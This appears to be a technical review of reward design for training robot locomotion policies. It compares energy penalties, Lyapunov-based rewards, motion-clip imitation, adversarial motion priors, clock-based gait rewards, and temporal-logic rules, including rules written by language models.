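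On a simulated 60 kg robot, the Unitree B1, this method kept violations near zero throughout training and earned up to 50 per cent more task reward than the comparison methods. A physical robot learned to walk from scratch in under an hour without falling. A fixed penalty also worked well on the simulated robot once a grid search had found a good weight, with three violations in 25,000 steps. Compared with that penalty, automatic adjustment mainly gave higher speed and removed the need to search for weights. The controller in these experiments was a rhythm generator with fixed sideways hip joints, so it had fewer ways to go wrong than a general neural network.

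### Task first, energy second

Another way to avoid choosing a fixed weight is to rank the objectives. Mahankali and colleagues used Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which looks for the policy that uses the least energy among those that do the task as well as possible. If walking and hopping do the task equally well, this objective favours whichever uses less energy, while potential-based shaping would leave them tied.

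EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone to find out how well the task can be done. The main policy is trained to save energy while matching the second policy's task reward. The algorithm increases the weight on the task when the main policy earns less task reward than the second, and reduces it when the main policy earns more.

Mahankali and colleagues compared EIPO with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, using nine fixed energy weights (one of them zero) and three seeds for each setting. When the task was to run as fast as possible in simulation, EIPO reached 2.86 metres per second. PPO reached 2.12 without an energy penalty and between 1.37 and 1.64 with one. On the real Go1, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating at the end of the test, while a PPO policy reached about 1.5. The PPO policy tested on the robot was one of the slower ones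 in simulation, but even the fastest PPO policy with an energy penalty was much slower than EIPO there.

EIPO was faster than PPO trained without an energy penalty, which is surprising because PPO was then maximising only the task reward. PPO must have stopped short of the best policy, which suggests that the energy term also helped the search. On rough ground, PPO performed poorly without an energy term and better with one, perhaps because the term improves exploration.

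In a broader test with turning commands, EIPO with only task and energy terms performed about as well as PPO with a standard shaped reward. It did better at high forward speeds and worse in fast turns. On flat ground it used slightly more energy than PPO with a tuned weight, which is consistent with its design of putting task performance before energy use. EIPO still needed some tuning, because Mahankali and colleagues chose a starting weight for each task (0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 on rough ground).

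### Shaping from control Lyapunov functions

In *CLF-RL*, Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1 humanoid with a reward built from a control Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory for proving that a system returns to a desired state. The function, V, is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere, and there must always be an available action that makes it shrink at a chosen rate. They computed a reference walk, then defined V from the robot's errors in position and velocity relative to that walk. One reward term is high when V is small, and another penalises the robot when V is not shrinking fast enough.

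An ordinary tracking reward gives the same score to a robot recovering from an error and to one getting worse, as long as their errors are equally large at that moment. The second Lyapunov term distinguishes the two by rewarding progress, as potential-based shaping does. Unlike potential-based shaping, the reward as a whole changes the objective, since the robot gets the most reward by following the reference. The full reward has seven weights, including three for effort, smoothness and joint limits and two for keeping the supporting foot still.

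On the real robot, Li and colleagues compared a policy trained with this reward to one trained with a long hand-tuned reward by loading a backpack with up to 3.55 kg. The Lyapunov policy kept its speed, while the hand-tuned policy drifted off the course and hit a table. In simulation, they moved the torso's centre of mass to 50 different positions, and the Lyapunov policies' speed varied less. These tests measure how well a trained policy performs when the robot changes, and give little evidence about differences between training runs. The hand-tuned policy also had no reference walk to follow, which may account for some of the difference.

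In *Chasing Stability* (2025), Olkin, Li and colleagues extended the method to running, where both feet leave the ground at times. Olkin, Compton and Ames then proved in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the best policy under such a reward brings the system back to the desired state exponentially fast from nearby states. They assume that a suitable Lyapunov function exists, along with a controller that makes it shrink and a best policy with a finite total cost. They checked the bounds numerically on two simple systems, one of them a pole balanced on a cart. The proof applies to the best policy, which training on a humanoid may not find.

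*Chasing Autonomy* (Olkin, Compton and colleagues, 2026) gives the Lyapunov form a fairer test by using the same reference for both rewards. It compares the two Lyapunov terms with ten ordinary tracking terms of the same total weight. The Lyapunov reward gave a lower tracking error with all four types of reference motion tested. With references optimised for the robot's dynamics, the average error in matching a commanded speed of 2.0 metres per second was 0.13 with the Lyapunov reward and 0.24 with the ordinary one. At 3.2 metres per second the ordinary reward was slightly better, 0.07 against 0.08.

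The choice of reference made a larger difference than the form of the reward. With the ordinary reward, switching to a human run fitted to the robot's joints but not to its dynamics raised the error at 2.0 metres per second from 0.24 to 1.67. That reference was a single fast run, so it conflicted with any command to go slower.

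## The case for imitating reference motion

A person who can do a cartwheel usually can't say what each joint does at each moment, and turning the movement into reward terms is harder still, but a motion-capture studio can record it in seconds. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) therefore rewarded simulated characters for copying recordings. They point out that penalties on effort or hard impacts take a lot of insight to design and often make a learned movement only slightly more natural.

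An imitation reward measures how far the body is from the recording, so a designer can change the behaviour by changing the recording and keep the same formula. Peng and colleagues used one formula to train a humanoid on 24 skills, including walking, crawling, a baseball pitch, a headspin and a backflip. Hand-shaped rewards would need different terms for almost every skill. A simulated Atlas robot, almost four times as heavy as the humanoid, also learned to walk with this formula, as did a dinosaur and a dragon. The humanoid earned 98.5 per cent of the highest possible imitation reward for walking, 73 per cent for the backflip and 48.5 per cent for a front flip, its worst skill.

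### Tracking a clip frame by frame

A DeepMimic policy receives a phase, a number that rises from 0 at the start of the recording to 1 at the end. At each step the program looks up the recorded pose for that phase and compares it with the character's pose. Joint angles make up 65 per cent of the imitation reward, the positions of the hands and feet 15 per cent, and joint velocities and the centre of mass 10 per cent each. The designer can add a task reward, such as one for walking in a given direction or hitting a target.

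Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, simplified this scheme for a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. Four equally weighted terms compare the position, orientation, velocity and rotation speed of selected body parts with the reference. Three penalties cover joint limits, abrupt changes of action and collisions between the robot's own body parts. Each tracking term has much the same form as the positive terms in the *SSR* reward:

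r = exp(−e²/σ²)

where e² is the squared error averaged over the body parts and σ is again the tolerance. The table shows what happens if σ is 0.3 m for position. The last column gives the slope of the term, meaning how fast the reward rises as the error shrinks, relative to its steepest point.

| Position error | Share of the term earned | Slope, relative to the steepest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.89 | 70% |
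| 0.2 m | 0.64 | 100% |
| 0.3 m | 0.37 | 86% |
| 0.5 m | 0.06 | 24% |
| 0.7 m | 0.004 | 2% |

*BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) derives this slope as (2/σ)√x·e⁻ˣ, where x = e²/σ². The slope peaks at x = ½, which here is an error of 0.21 m. A robot that is 0.7 m off gets almost no reward, even after a small improvement, so training gets hardly any information about how to improve. A larger σ would help, but it also reduces the penalty for small errors. With σ at 0.6 m, an error of 0.1 m lowers the term by only 3 per cent.

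Averaging over body parts also leaves some freedom. A robot with 14 tracked parts still earns 93 per cent of the position term if one foot is 0.3 m out of place and the rest are exactly right. Liao and colleagues end the episode when the height of a hand or foot strays too far from the reference, which rules out some of these errors.

The recording also helps solve the search problem. A character that always starts a backflip from standing has to learn a good jump first, and until it can land, jumping brings less reward than staying on the ground. Peng and colleagues started each episode at a random point in the recording, so some episodes began in mid-air and the character discovered early that completing the rotation brings reward. They also ended an episode when the character fell. With a fixed starting pose and episodes of fixed length, the character often failed at the difficult movements.

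Liao and colleagues went further and started more episodes just before the moments where the robot tended to fail. Without this change, the robot still got stuck at moments such as a cartwheel after 30,000 rounds of training on three recordings of several minutes each. With the change and the same reward, it could complete each recording after 8,000 to 10,000 rounds.

Liao and colleagues trained policies for 25 long motion recordings with one set of hyperparameters, and the policies completed all 25 in simulation. The physical G1 robot performed excerpts that included two cartwheels in a row, sprints, a jump with a full turn and a Charleston. The reference moves with the robot so that it can recover from a push without running back to its original path. The target poses keep their recorded height but take their horizontal position and heading from the robot. The robot can therefore perform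 the movement in a somewhat different place, but it must still follow the recorded poses closely.

### Clean references and short rewards

Software must convert a recording of a person's motion to fit a robot with different proportions and joints. This step, called retargeting, often produces feet that slide along the floor or hands that pass through a box. A robot rewarded for copying such a motion is being trained to do something physically impossible. Even a reference that fits the joints may not suit the robot's dynamics, as Olkin and colleagues found with their human run.

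In *OmniRetarget*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the hand-made penalties in earlier humanoid work, such as those for foot contact, slipping and time in the air, only compensated for poor reference motions. Their retargeting program connects points on the body, the objects and the ground into a mesh, then deforms the mesh as little as possible while fitting it to the robot. Hard constraints keep feet from sliding, bodies from overlapping and joints from exceeding their limits.

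With these references, they needed only five reward terms: one for tracking the body, one for tracking any object, and the same three penalties that Liao and colleagues used. They also reused the weights without tuning them. The body term combines position, orientation and two kinds of velocity, so counting these separately would give more than five terms. The G1 learned a 30-second sequence in which it carried a chair to a platform, stepped on the chair to climb up, leapt off and rolled.

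Yang and colleagues tested whether the references matter by training policies on 39 difficult motions with the same reward and hyperparameters, changing only the retargeting method. The table gives average success rates in simulation.

| Retargeting method | Carrying objects | Climbing on terrain |
|---|---|---|
| OmniRetarget | 82% | 95% |
| PHC | 71% | 53% |
| GMR | 51% | 79% |
| VideoMimic | 4% | 52% |

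For movement on flat ground without objects, OmniRetarget and a high-quality dataset from the robot's manufacturer both reached 100 per cent success. Better retargeting therefore helped most where the robot had to touch something other than a flat floor. Yang and colleagues report how much success varied between motions, but not how much it varied between seeds.

These results support the claim that clean references make a short reward sufficient. They only indirectly support the claim that the old penalties did nothing except compensate for poor references, because the experiment did not test poor references with the penalties added back. The design work also moves to the retargeting program, although most of its constraints are physical limits, as are many of those that Kim and colleagues used.

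Even with clean references, Yang and colleagues had to loosen the tracking reward for one motion, a backflip off a wall. A human foot bends to grip the wall, but the robot's rigid foot has to lie flatter against it, so strict tracking would have rewarded the human's foot position over the one that suits the robot. They removed the reward for matching the foot's orientation and raised the allowed position error for hands and feet from 0.25 to 0.5 metres. The physical robot then completed the flip in all five attempts.

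Tracking also limited how far Yang and colleagues' policies could adapt to new situations. When the team varied the shapes and positions of boxes during training but kept the original reference, the policies did poorly because they had trouble exploring far from it. The team instead used a program to compute a new reference for each variation from the same human recording, which let the policies handle more situations. Their success rate was 79 per cent across this enlarged set, against 82 per cent for the original motions alone.

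Animals are harder to record than people, and imaginary creatures cannot be recorded. For the dinosaur and the dragon, Peng and colleagues used motions that artists had animated by hand. Hand animation works for a film character, but an animator can easily draw a movement that a real robot's motors cannot produce.

### Matching a style instead of a clip

Often the designer wants a robot that moves like the recording without copying it frame by frame. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, developed adversarial motion priors for this purpose. They train a second neural network, the discriminator D, alongside the policy. It receives two consecutive states of the body and learns to output 1 if they come from the recordings and −1 if they come from the policy. The policy earns the style reward

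max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

which is 1 when D = 1, 0.75 when D = 0, and 0 when D = −1. A simple task reward, such as one for reaching a target, makes up the other half of the total. As the policy gets better at producing lifelike movement, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

A short calculation shows what this reward encourages. If a transition between two states has frequency p in the recordings and q in the policy's behaviour, the discriminator's error is smallest when

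D = (p − q)/(p + q)

A transition that is three times as common in the recordings as in the policy's behaviour gives D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.94. If it is three times as common in the policy's behaviour, D is −0.5 and the reward is 0.44. The policy therefore earns more reward by making more of the transitions that are rarer in its behaviour than in the recordings. If its behaviour matches the recordings perfectly, D is 0 everywhere and every transition earns 0.75.

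The reward for a given movement changes during training. It also differs between runs with different seeds, even when they use the same recordings and the same rule for learning the reward, because each run trains its own discriminator.

Matching a distribution constrains the policy less than tracking a clip. A tracker has to be in the pose of frame 40 when the clip reaches frame 40. Under a motion prior, the policy can pause, repeat a section or join two clips, as long as each transition resembles one in the recordings. A discriminator that receives only two consecutive states can't detect patterns over a longer stretch. If the recordings contain both normal and limping steps, for example, it can't penalise a limp on every third step.

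This freedom is useful when the task requires several movements. Peng and colleagues trained characters to walk up to a target and punch it, or to run, jump and roll through an obstacle course, using unlabelled recordings and no planner to choose which clip to follow. The same set of clips could serve several tasks, and different sets could produce different styles for one task. Escontrela and colleagues later used motion priors in place of complex hand-made rewards to train a four-legged robot.

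Adversarial training tends to be unstable because the policy and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other. Peng and colleagues found they needed to penalize sharp changes in the discriminator's output around the recorded examples. The designer therefore has another weight to set, although this weight is part of the discriminator's training rather than the reward.

### Replacing the weights with a discriminator

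A single tracking reward formula can serve many movements, but its weights and error scales can need tuning, like those of any shaped reward, and may not carry over to another body. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, tried six settings of the DeepMimic reward on about an hour and a half of human motion. Three similar settings worked well, one produced visibly jittery motion, one learned slowly, and one did badly on every measure. The researchers also had to retune the reward when they moved from a simulated humanoid to a simulated Sony EVAL robot.

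An alternative, the adversarial differential discriminator (ADD), combines the precision of tracking with a learned reward. At each step, the program subtracts the character's state from the reference state and collects the differences in one list, Δ. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's lists from a list of zeros, which represents perfect tracking and is its only positive example. The policy's reward is −log(1 − D(Δ)), where D here lies between 0 and 1. As the policy learns the easy parts of the movement, the discriminator gives more weight to the remaining errors, so the designer doesn't have to adjust the weighting.

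A discriminator with a single positive example could output 1 for an input of exactly zero and 0 for everything else, which would give the policy no signal about how to improve. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by penalising sharp changes in the discriminator's output around the policy's errors. Without that penalty, training often failed.

The table compares the three methods on individual clips, with five seeds each. It gives the average position error in centimetres and the standard deviation between seeds.

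| Movement | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 13.2 ± 2.1 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0.9 ± 0.1 |
| Run | 16.3 ± 0.8 | 1.3 ± 0.2 | 16.5 ± 1.7 |
| Cartwheel | 7.6 ± 0.6 | 14.4 ± 15.3 | 1.7 ± 0.0 |
| Backflip | 26.7 ± 1.5 | 11.1 ± 5.4 | 6.2 ± 0.1 |
| Vault over boxes | 21.4 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 0.6 | 3.0 ± 0.1 |
| Roll | 14.1 ± 3.1 | 11.5 ± 13.2 | 15.2 ± 0.5 |

AMP's large errors mostly result from its design, since a policy that walks naturally but out of step with the clip scores badly on this measure. The differences between seeds are more informative for DeepMimic. On the cartwheel and the backflip, about half of its seeds got stuck in local optima, even though every run had the same recording to copy. Zhang and colleagues switched off a rule that ends an episode when the pose strays too far from the reference, because AMP cannot use it. With that rule, fewer runs might have got stuck.

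ADD varied less between seeds, but its characters consistently learned to lie down and get up again instead of rolling. In a sideways flip, they stayed standing. ADD also tracked running poorly. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the body's overall position takes up only three numbers in a long list of differences. A designer who weights the terms by hand can give those three numbers more importance.

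ADD still needs some manual weighting. When Zhang and colleagues added commands for speed and direction, they multiplied the command errors by 50 before passing them to the discriminator. They also lowered the penalty on sharp changes for a climbing motion. But ADD has far fewer settings than the DeepMimic reward, and it can work without a recording if the designer supplies target values. On a simulated Go1 robot, Zhang and colleagues replaced a tuned reward with a list of 12 targets, such as a trunk height of 0.3 metres. The robot lifted its feet higher and took longer strides than with the tuned reward, but followed speed commands slightly less well.

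### Trackers in late 2026

Until recently, training one policy to track a whole library of motions took hours or days on several graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues needed a week to train a DeepMimic policy on their hour and a half of motion. Chen trained a policy for a simulated G1 on 40 clips, almost two and a half hours of motion, in 3.4 minutes on a single RTX 4090. The robots, simulators and stopping rules differ, so comparing these times gives only a rough idea of progress.

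Most of the speed-up comes from a different learning method. *SuperMimic* (2026), on which Chen builds, trains a neural network to predict how the robot will move and uses it to calculate how a small change in the policy would affect future reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to estimate this effect by trial and error. The reward is still a sum of exponential tracking terms with a penalty on abrupt actions. Chen's policy also outputs only a correction to the reference's next joint angles, so it starts close to the reference, where the slope of the tracking terms is large enough to guide learning. Without this correction scheme, the policy needed 23 per cent more training rounds to reach the target score.

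Chen trained with three seeds, and the runs took 3.3, 3.3 and 3.5 minutes to reach a fixed standard of a high average score and no failed clip at three checkpoints in a row. Each run's average position error was then between 4.0 and 4.1 centimetres. We can learn more about run-to-run variation from these errors than from equal returns, because two policies that are both within about 4 centimetres of the same reference on average can be at most about 8 centimetres from each other on average. This limit applies only to poses relative to the body, since the robots were free to drift across the floor.

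The policies were less consistent in avoiding falls. In one of the three runs, the policy met the standard but at a later checkpoint failed all four tests on a clip of falling and getting up. Another persistent failure, in an earlier version of the method, depended on how much the policy practised the difficult moment. The policy could learn the clip when it trained on that clip alone, but when it trained on 40 clips, only about 1 per cent of episodes started in the ten seconds before that moment. Raising this to 10 per cent removed the failure in the one seed tested. All of Chen's results are from simulation.

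### Steering and switching between styles

A policy that tracks a library of clips still needs a way to select its next movement. Liao and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, on the output of their trackers. An operator can steer the model without retraining it by using a simple cost function, such as one for following a joystick or avoiding an obstacle. The model followed a series of joystick commands in 40 of 50 trials, but it often stayed stuck in its current skill when it had to switch to a very different one.

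Motion priors have a related problem when the recordings contain several styles. Suppose half the recordings show walking, half show trotting, and the policy only trots. Its trotting transitions are twice as common as in the recordings, so D is −1/3 and they get a style reward of 0.56, while walking transitions would get 1. With half the total weight on style, switching to walking would increase the weighted style reward by 0.22 per step. If walking reduces the weighted task reward by more than that, perhaps because it is too slow, the policy will keep trotting.

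The designer can train a separate discriminator for each style and use a command to select one. This works best when the styles are clearly distinct. A brisk walk and a slow jog share many poses, so a movement between them may score fairly well under both discriminators. The policy may then learn the easier style or a hybrid, regardless of the command.

Recordings also have no parameter for raising the step or lowering the trunk. In *MoRE* (2025), a method for training humanoids to walk in several human-like gaits, the learned gaits closely followed the reference motions, and the researchers added hand-written gait rewards to adjust them.

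## The case for rewards built from adjustable rules

To make a robot take longer strides, a designer who works from recordings has to find or compute another recording. Changing one number would be easier. Siekmann and colleagues designed their reward for two-legged gaits around a few such numbers and left the rest of the movement to training.

One argument for rewards built from adjustable rules is that the alternatives all have drawbacks. A vague reward produces very different policies, a hand-tuned reward suits only one gait, and a reference motion captures only a small part of the variation a gait needs on different ground. A robot that closely follows the reference may therefore miss a sturdier or more efficient version of the same gait.

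The approach relies on the difference between a foot's swing phase, when it moves through the air with no force on it, and its stance phase, when it is on the ground with force on it and hardly moves. All the common two-legged gaits are repeating patterns of these phases, so a designer can describe a gait by setting when each foot should be in each phase.

### A reward that follows a clock

The reward depends on the robot's state *s* and on the cycle time φ, which runs from 0 to 1 during each gait cycle and then starts again:

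R(s, φ) = β + Σ cᵢ · Iᵢ(φ) · qᵢ(s)

Each qᵢ is a measurement, such as the force on the left foot. The phase indicator Iᵢ is 1 while a phase is active and 0 otherwise. The coefficient cᵢ is −1 if the measurement should be small during that phase and 0 if it doesn't matter, and β is a constant. In swing, force has a coefficient of −1 and speed has 0. In stance, the two are swapped. These terms don't specify how high the foot should rise, where it should land or how the knee should bend.

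With a sharp boundary between phases, a foot that landed a few milliseconds early would go from no penalty to the full one. Siekmann and colleagues smooth the boundary by treating the start time A and end time B of each phase as random. Both follow a Von Mises distribution, which is roughly a bell curve wrapped around a circle. The probability that the phase is active is then

P(I(φ) = 1) = P(A < φ) · (1 − P(B < φ))

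Training uses this probability in place of the indicator. At the average start time of a phase, the probability is about one half, so the foot gets half the penalty. Siekmann and colleagues found that smoothing made learning more stable and consistent, but they give no figures.

Two settings then determine the gait. The swing ratio is the share of the cycle each foot spends in the air, and the offset is the delay between the left foot's schedule and the right foot's.

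| Gait | Offset between the feet | Swing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 0 | moderate to high |
| Galloping | between 0 and 0.5 | moderate to high |
| Walking | 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Running | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Standing | any | close to 0 |

The offset and swing ratio determine whether a gait is a walk or a run. With an offset of 0.5 and a swing ratio of 0.6, each foot is on the ground for 40 per cent of the cycle, and the two stances don't overlap. Both feet are therefore in the air for the remaining 20 per cent, which makes the gait a run. Skipping needs four phases per foot instead of two, because each foot lands twice before the other takes over. The four phases are two swings and two stances, and the offset is again 0.5.

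The policy also needs timing information, so it receives two sine waves, one for each foot, and the share of the cycle that each phase takes up. Without these inputs, the same pose would earn different rewards at different moments for no reason the policy could observe.

### One instant of a walk

Suppose the left foot is mid-swing and the right foot is mid-stance. The published measurements are 1 − exp(−F²/100) for a force of F newtons and 1 − exp(−2v²) for a speed of v metres per second. The table gives invented values for this instant and the resulting penalties.

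| | Left foot (swing) | Right foot (stance) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 20 N: penalty 0.98 | 300 N: no penalty |
| Speed | 2 m/s: no penalty | 0.1 m/s: penalty 0.02 |

The left foot is scuffing the ground with a force of 20 N, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, and incurs almost the full penalty of 1. The right foot carries the robot's weight without penalty but incurs a small one for slipping. Half a cycle later the phases have swapped, and 300 N on the right foot would incur the maximum penalty.

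The force penalty rises steeply and then flattens out. It is 0.22 at 5 N, 0.63 at 10 N, and practically 1 above 30 N. It therefore works almost like a contact switch, which gives the designer close control over timing. But as with tracking terms at large errors, a policy that presses its swing foot down with 150 N gains nothing by easing off to 100 N.

Timing also has a large weight. In the multi-gait version of the reward, the foot terms have a weight of 0.4, so the scuff lowers the reward by 0.39 at that step. Completely ignoring the commanded forward speed would lower it by at most 0.3.

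Besides the four foot terms, the reward has one term each for forward speed, sideways speed and heading, and one penalty each for abrupt actions, torque and a shaking pelvis. Some hand-shaped rewards also have about ten terms, but here the designer can keep all ten and move from walking to hopping by changing the offset.

### Results on the robot Cassie

Siekmann and colleagues trained policies in simulation for Cassie, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, then ran them on the real robot. Each policy took 24 to 36 hours to train. With the reward settings held constant, policies easily learned single gaits such as walking, running, hopping or skipping. In simulation, the measured forces on the feet rose and fell at the times set by the reward. Outdoors and without camera input, a policy trained on several gaits hopped on and off a pavement, walked with one foot on a kerb and ran down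 five stairs.

Training one policy for several gaits was harder. A policy could learn a range of swing ratios with the offset fixed, which was enough to go from walking to running. When both settings varied, some policies walked lopsidedly instead of hopping, or blended all the gaits they were meant to learn. The single formula was not quite enough for a policy that had to switch between gaits, so Siekmann and colleagues added a small amount of ordinary reward shaping, using penalties that apply only to certain commands. One penalises distance between the feet when the command is to hop, and another keeps the robot still when the command is to stand.

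Siekmann and colleagues aimed for reliable gaits across random seeds and hyperparameters, but they report no measure of reliability, such as how many runs produced the right gait or how much the gaits differed. The nearest figures come from a follow-up, *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (Siekmann, Green and colleagues, 2021), which used the same kind of reward and trained each version with five random seeds. For policies trained on flat ground, the cost of transport, a measure of energy use, averaged 0.38 at 1 metre per second, with a standard deviation of 0.02. That is about 5 per cent of the mean, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the five gaits were similar.

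The follow-up gives better evidence that the reward lets policies adapt. The researchers added randomly generated stairs to the training ground but no new reward terms. Their first successful policies used a more complicated reward, but careful tests showed that the additions were unnecessary. The new policies lifted their feet much higher and brought them down more steeply than policies trained on flat ground, although the timing rules were the same. On a real outdoor staircase, one of them completed eight of ten climbs and all ten descents. The high steps used more energy, and the new policies' average cost of transport on flat ground was 0.46. A reward for copying a recorded flat-ground walk would have penalised these steps.

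### Choosing the settings

Someone still has to decide how long each foot should spend in the air. Crowley, Dao and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* that earlier researchers' hand-tuned mapping from speed to swing ratio and step frequency was far from the best values. They trained one Cassie policy on a wide band of settings around that mapping, at speeds of up to 5 metres per second. They then tried combinations of settings in simulation and scored each for speed error, energy, torque and motor speed.

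At most running speeds, the best gaits had long, infrequent strides with more time in the air, although the researchers had expected fast running to need quick steps. These gaits resembled human running more closely than the hand-tuned gaits did. With a controller built on these results, Cassie set the Guinness World Record for the fastest 100 metres by a two-legged robot. Most combinations of the two settings matched the commanded speed to within 0.2 metres per second, so the speed command alone would hardly have distinguished between them. Because there were only two settings, one trained policy was enough to compare all the combinations, whereas new reward weights require a new training run.

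The running policy could not stand still and could at best step in place, so Crowley and colleagues added a separate standing policy and worked out when to switch between the two. Van Marum and colleagues, from the same university, consider this a general weakness of clock-based rewards. They ask what the clock should do while the robot stands, and note that a robot recovering from a shove may have to move its feet at times that don't fit the clock's schedule.

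Van Marum and colleagues compared two policies on the humanoid Digit, one trained on the clock-based reward and one on their own reward, which favours single-foot contact without a schedule. The policy without a clock withstood forward and backward pushes better, though its results for sideways pushes were erratic. When the robot turned on the spot for one second, the clock-based policy drifted further, because the clock signals jumped as it changed from standing to stepping. But the clock-based policy followed speed commands more accurately, averaging 1.04 metres per second when the command was 1, against 1.13 for the other policy. Its speed also changed a third as much between simulation and the real robot, and the researchers suggest that the constraint of the clock may have helped.

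Many humanoid controllers still use a fixed clock, according to *TactileStep* (2026), which divides the cycle further by adding short phases around touchdown so that penalties for hard landings apply only then. *Contrastive Representation Learning for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) loosens the scheme by letting the policy adjust the step frequency and the offset of each foot. *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025) keeps the penalties on foot force and foot speed but tightens the scheme by adding a reward for tracking planned joint angles. This reward is meant to speed up learning, and it brings the method closer to imitation.

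### Rules about the order of footfalls

Siekmann and colleagues left open how easily their method would extend to four-legged robots. *Walk These Ways* adapted the periodic reward to four legs. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules* (DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang, 2024) replaced the clock with rules about the order in which the feet touch the ground.

They used a reward machine, a small diagram of states with a rule for moving from each state to the next. For a trot it has two states. One rule requires the front-left and back-right feet to be in the air and the other two on the ground, and the other rule requires the opposite. Each time the robot reaches the next pattern, the machine changes state and the robot earns a bonus. None of the six gaits they trained needed more than five states.

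The bonus multiplies an ordinary walking reward, which has eight terms for following commands and moving smoothly, by 1,000. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, so one correct change of footing earns as much as a whole episode of equally good walking in the wrong pattern. With this bonus, the robot would change its footing as fast as it could. DeFazio and colleagues therefore set a minimum time between changes, 0.12 to 0.24 seconds for most gaits, which also lets an operator control the rhythm. They counted a foot as airborne only if it was more than 3 centimetres off the ground, which sets a minimum step height without a separate reward term.

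To test the method, DeFazio and colleagues trained five seeds per gait and compared the full version with three others. One removed the machine's state from the policy's observations, another replaced it with the current foot contacts, and the third replaced it with the foot contacts and the previous 12 time steps. The full version learned fastest for all six gaits, by the widest margin for the half-bound, which has the most complicated pattern. All four versions had the same reward, so the experiment shows that a policy learns faster when its observations include its place in the sequence. It doesn't compare the rules with a periodic, hand-shaped or imitation reward. DeFazio and colleagues argue that no existing method could specify arbitrary gaits without much more manual work.

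All six gaits worked on a real Unitree A1. In simulation, the trot used the least energy per metre on flat ground, less than half as much as the bound. On a steep simulated climb, the pace, in which the legs on one side move together, used a third less energy than the trot. DeFazio and colleagues trained a separate policy for each gait and did not study how a robot should switch between them.

### Rules with a margin

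A reward machine registers only whether the robot has reached a pattern. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, can also express by how much the robot meets or misses a requirement. Its main operators are "always" and "eventually". Suppose the trunk must always tilt less than 10 degrees, and the last three readings were 4, 6 and 12 degrees. The margins below the limit are 6, 4 and −2. The score is the smallest margin, −2, so the robot has broken the rule by 2 degrees. If the rule were that the trunk must eventually tilt less than 10 degrees, the score would be the largest margin, 6.

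*Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) used such scores as a reward for Barkour, a four-legged robot from Google. In simulation, a single policy had to walk at speeds up to 0.7 metres per second, trot at speeds up to 1.7, and bound above that. For trotting, the rules cover how closely the diagonal legs are synchronised and how often exactly two feet are on the ground. For bounding, they require some time with all feet in the air and limit the use of diagonal pairs. The program computes the scores over the most recent steps and combines them into three groups, for safety, following commands and gait.

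The researchers set thresholds, such as the minimum acceptable time in the air, from 50 runs of an expert policy for each speed range. They had trained these experts with a revised version of Barkour's existing reward. Temporal logic made the final reward easier to read, but the researchers first had to get usable gaits from a more conventional reward.

The length of the window over which the program applied the rules affected the gait. With a one-step window, the policy followed speed commands in every trial but did not consistently produce the intended gaits. With windows of at least 10 steps (0.2 seconds), it produced them consistently but was no better at following commands. A designer who looked only at the task metric would have chosen the one-step window and lost the information that determined the gait.

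No single window suited every change of gait. With a window of 10 steps, the robot switched from trotting to bounding in 50 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the speeds, but from bounding to trotting in at most 10 per cent. With 20 steps, it switched from bounding to trotting in at least 85 per cent of trials, but from trotting to bounding in at most 30 per cent. Changes between walking and trotting almost always worked.

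### Rules written by language models

Writing temporal logic takes expertise that many robot designers lack. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (September 2026), Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6, write the rules from a description of the task. The models supplied only the form of each rule. The thresholds again came from the expert runs, and the researchers discarded any rule that the experts broke more than half the time.

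The table compares policies at nine commanded speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second. A policy counts as following a command if its average speed is within 15 per cent of the commanded speed. The researchers judged the gaits by eye. In Text2Reward, a language model, here GPT-5.5, writes the reward code directly.

| Source of the reward | Speeds at which the robot followed commands | Speeds at which it also used the prescribed gait |
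|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic written by people | 9 | 9 |
| Temporal logic written by Qwen 3.6 | 9 | 4 |
| Temporal logic written by GPT-5.5 | 6 | 5, and partly at a sixth |
| Text2Reward | 6 | 3 |
| Expert policies, switched by speed | 6 | 6 |

The rules written by people did best. The experts failed only above 1.8 metres per second, the top speed in their bounding data, so the policy trained with those rules went beyond the examples used to set the rules' thresholds. The policy trained with Qwen's rules kept up at every speed but used the wrong gait at the five lowest speeds.

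That policy also made little use of temporal logic, because the researchers picked the best window for each language model and Qwen's was a single step. With a window of 30 steps, the success rate of Qwen's rules fell from 100 to 28 per cent. An "always" rule takes the worst value in the window, so a stumble keeps lowering the reward until the stumble drops out of the window. Atasever and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for the algorithm to identify which actions were responsible.

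They also trained policies with no prescribed gait. The policies trained with GPT-5.5's rules and with Text2Reward succeeded at all nine speeds, mostly with a lower cost of transport than the policies that had to change gait. However, both used something like a bound throughout, and at 0.3 metres per second the robot bounced with quick steps. Liang and colleagues' robot had also bounced at every speed when its reward had no energy term. Without a prescribed gait, the policy trained with Qwen's rules failed at 1.6 metres per second and above, which reversed the ranking of the two language models.

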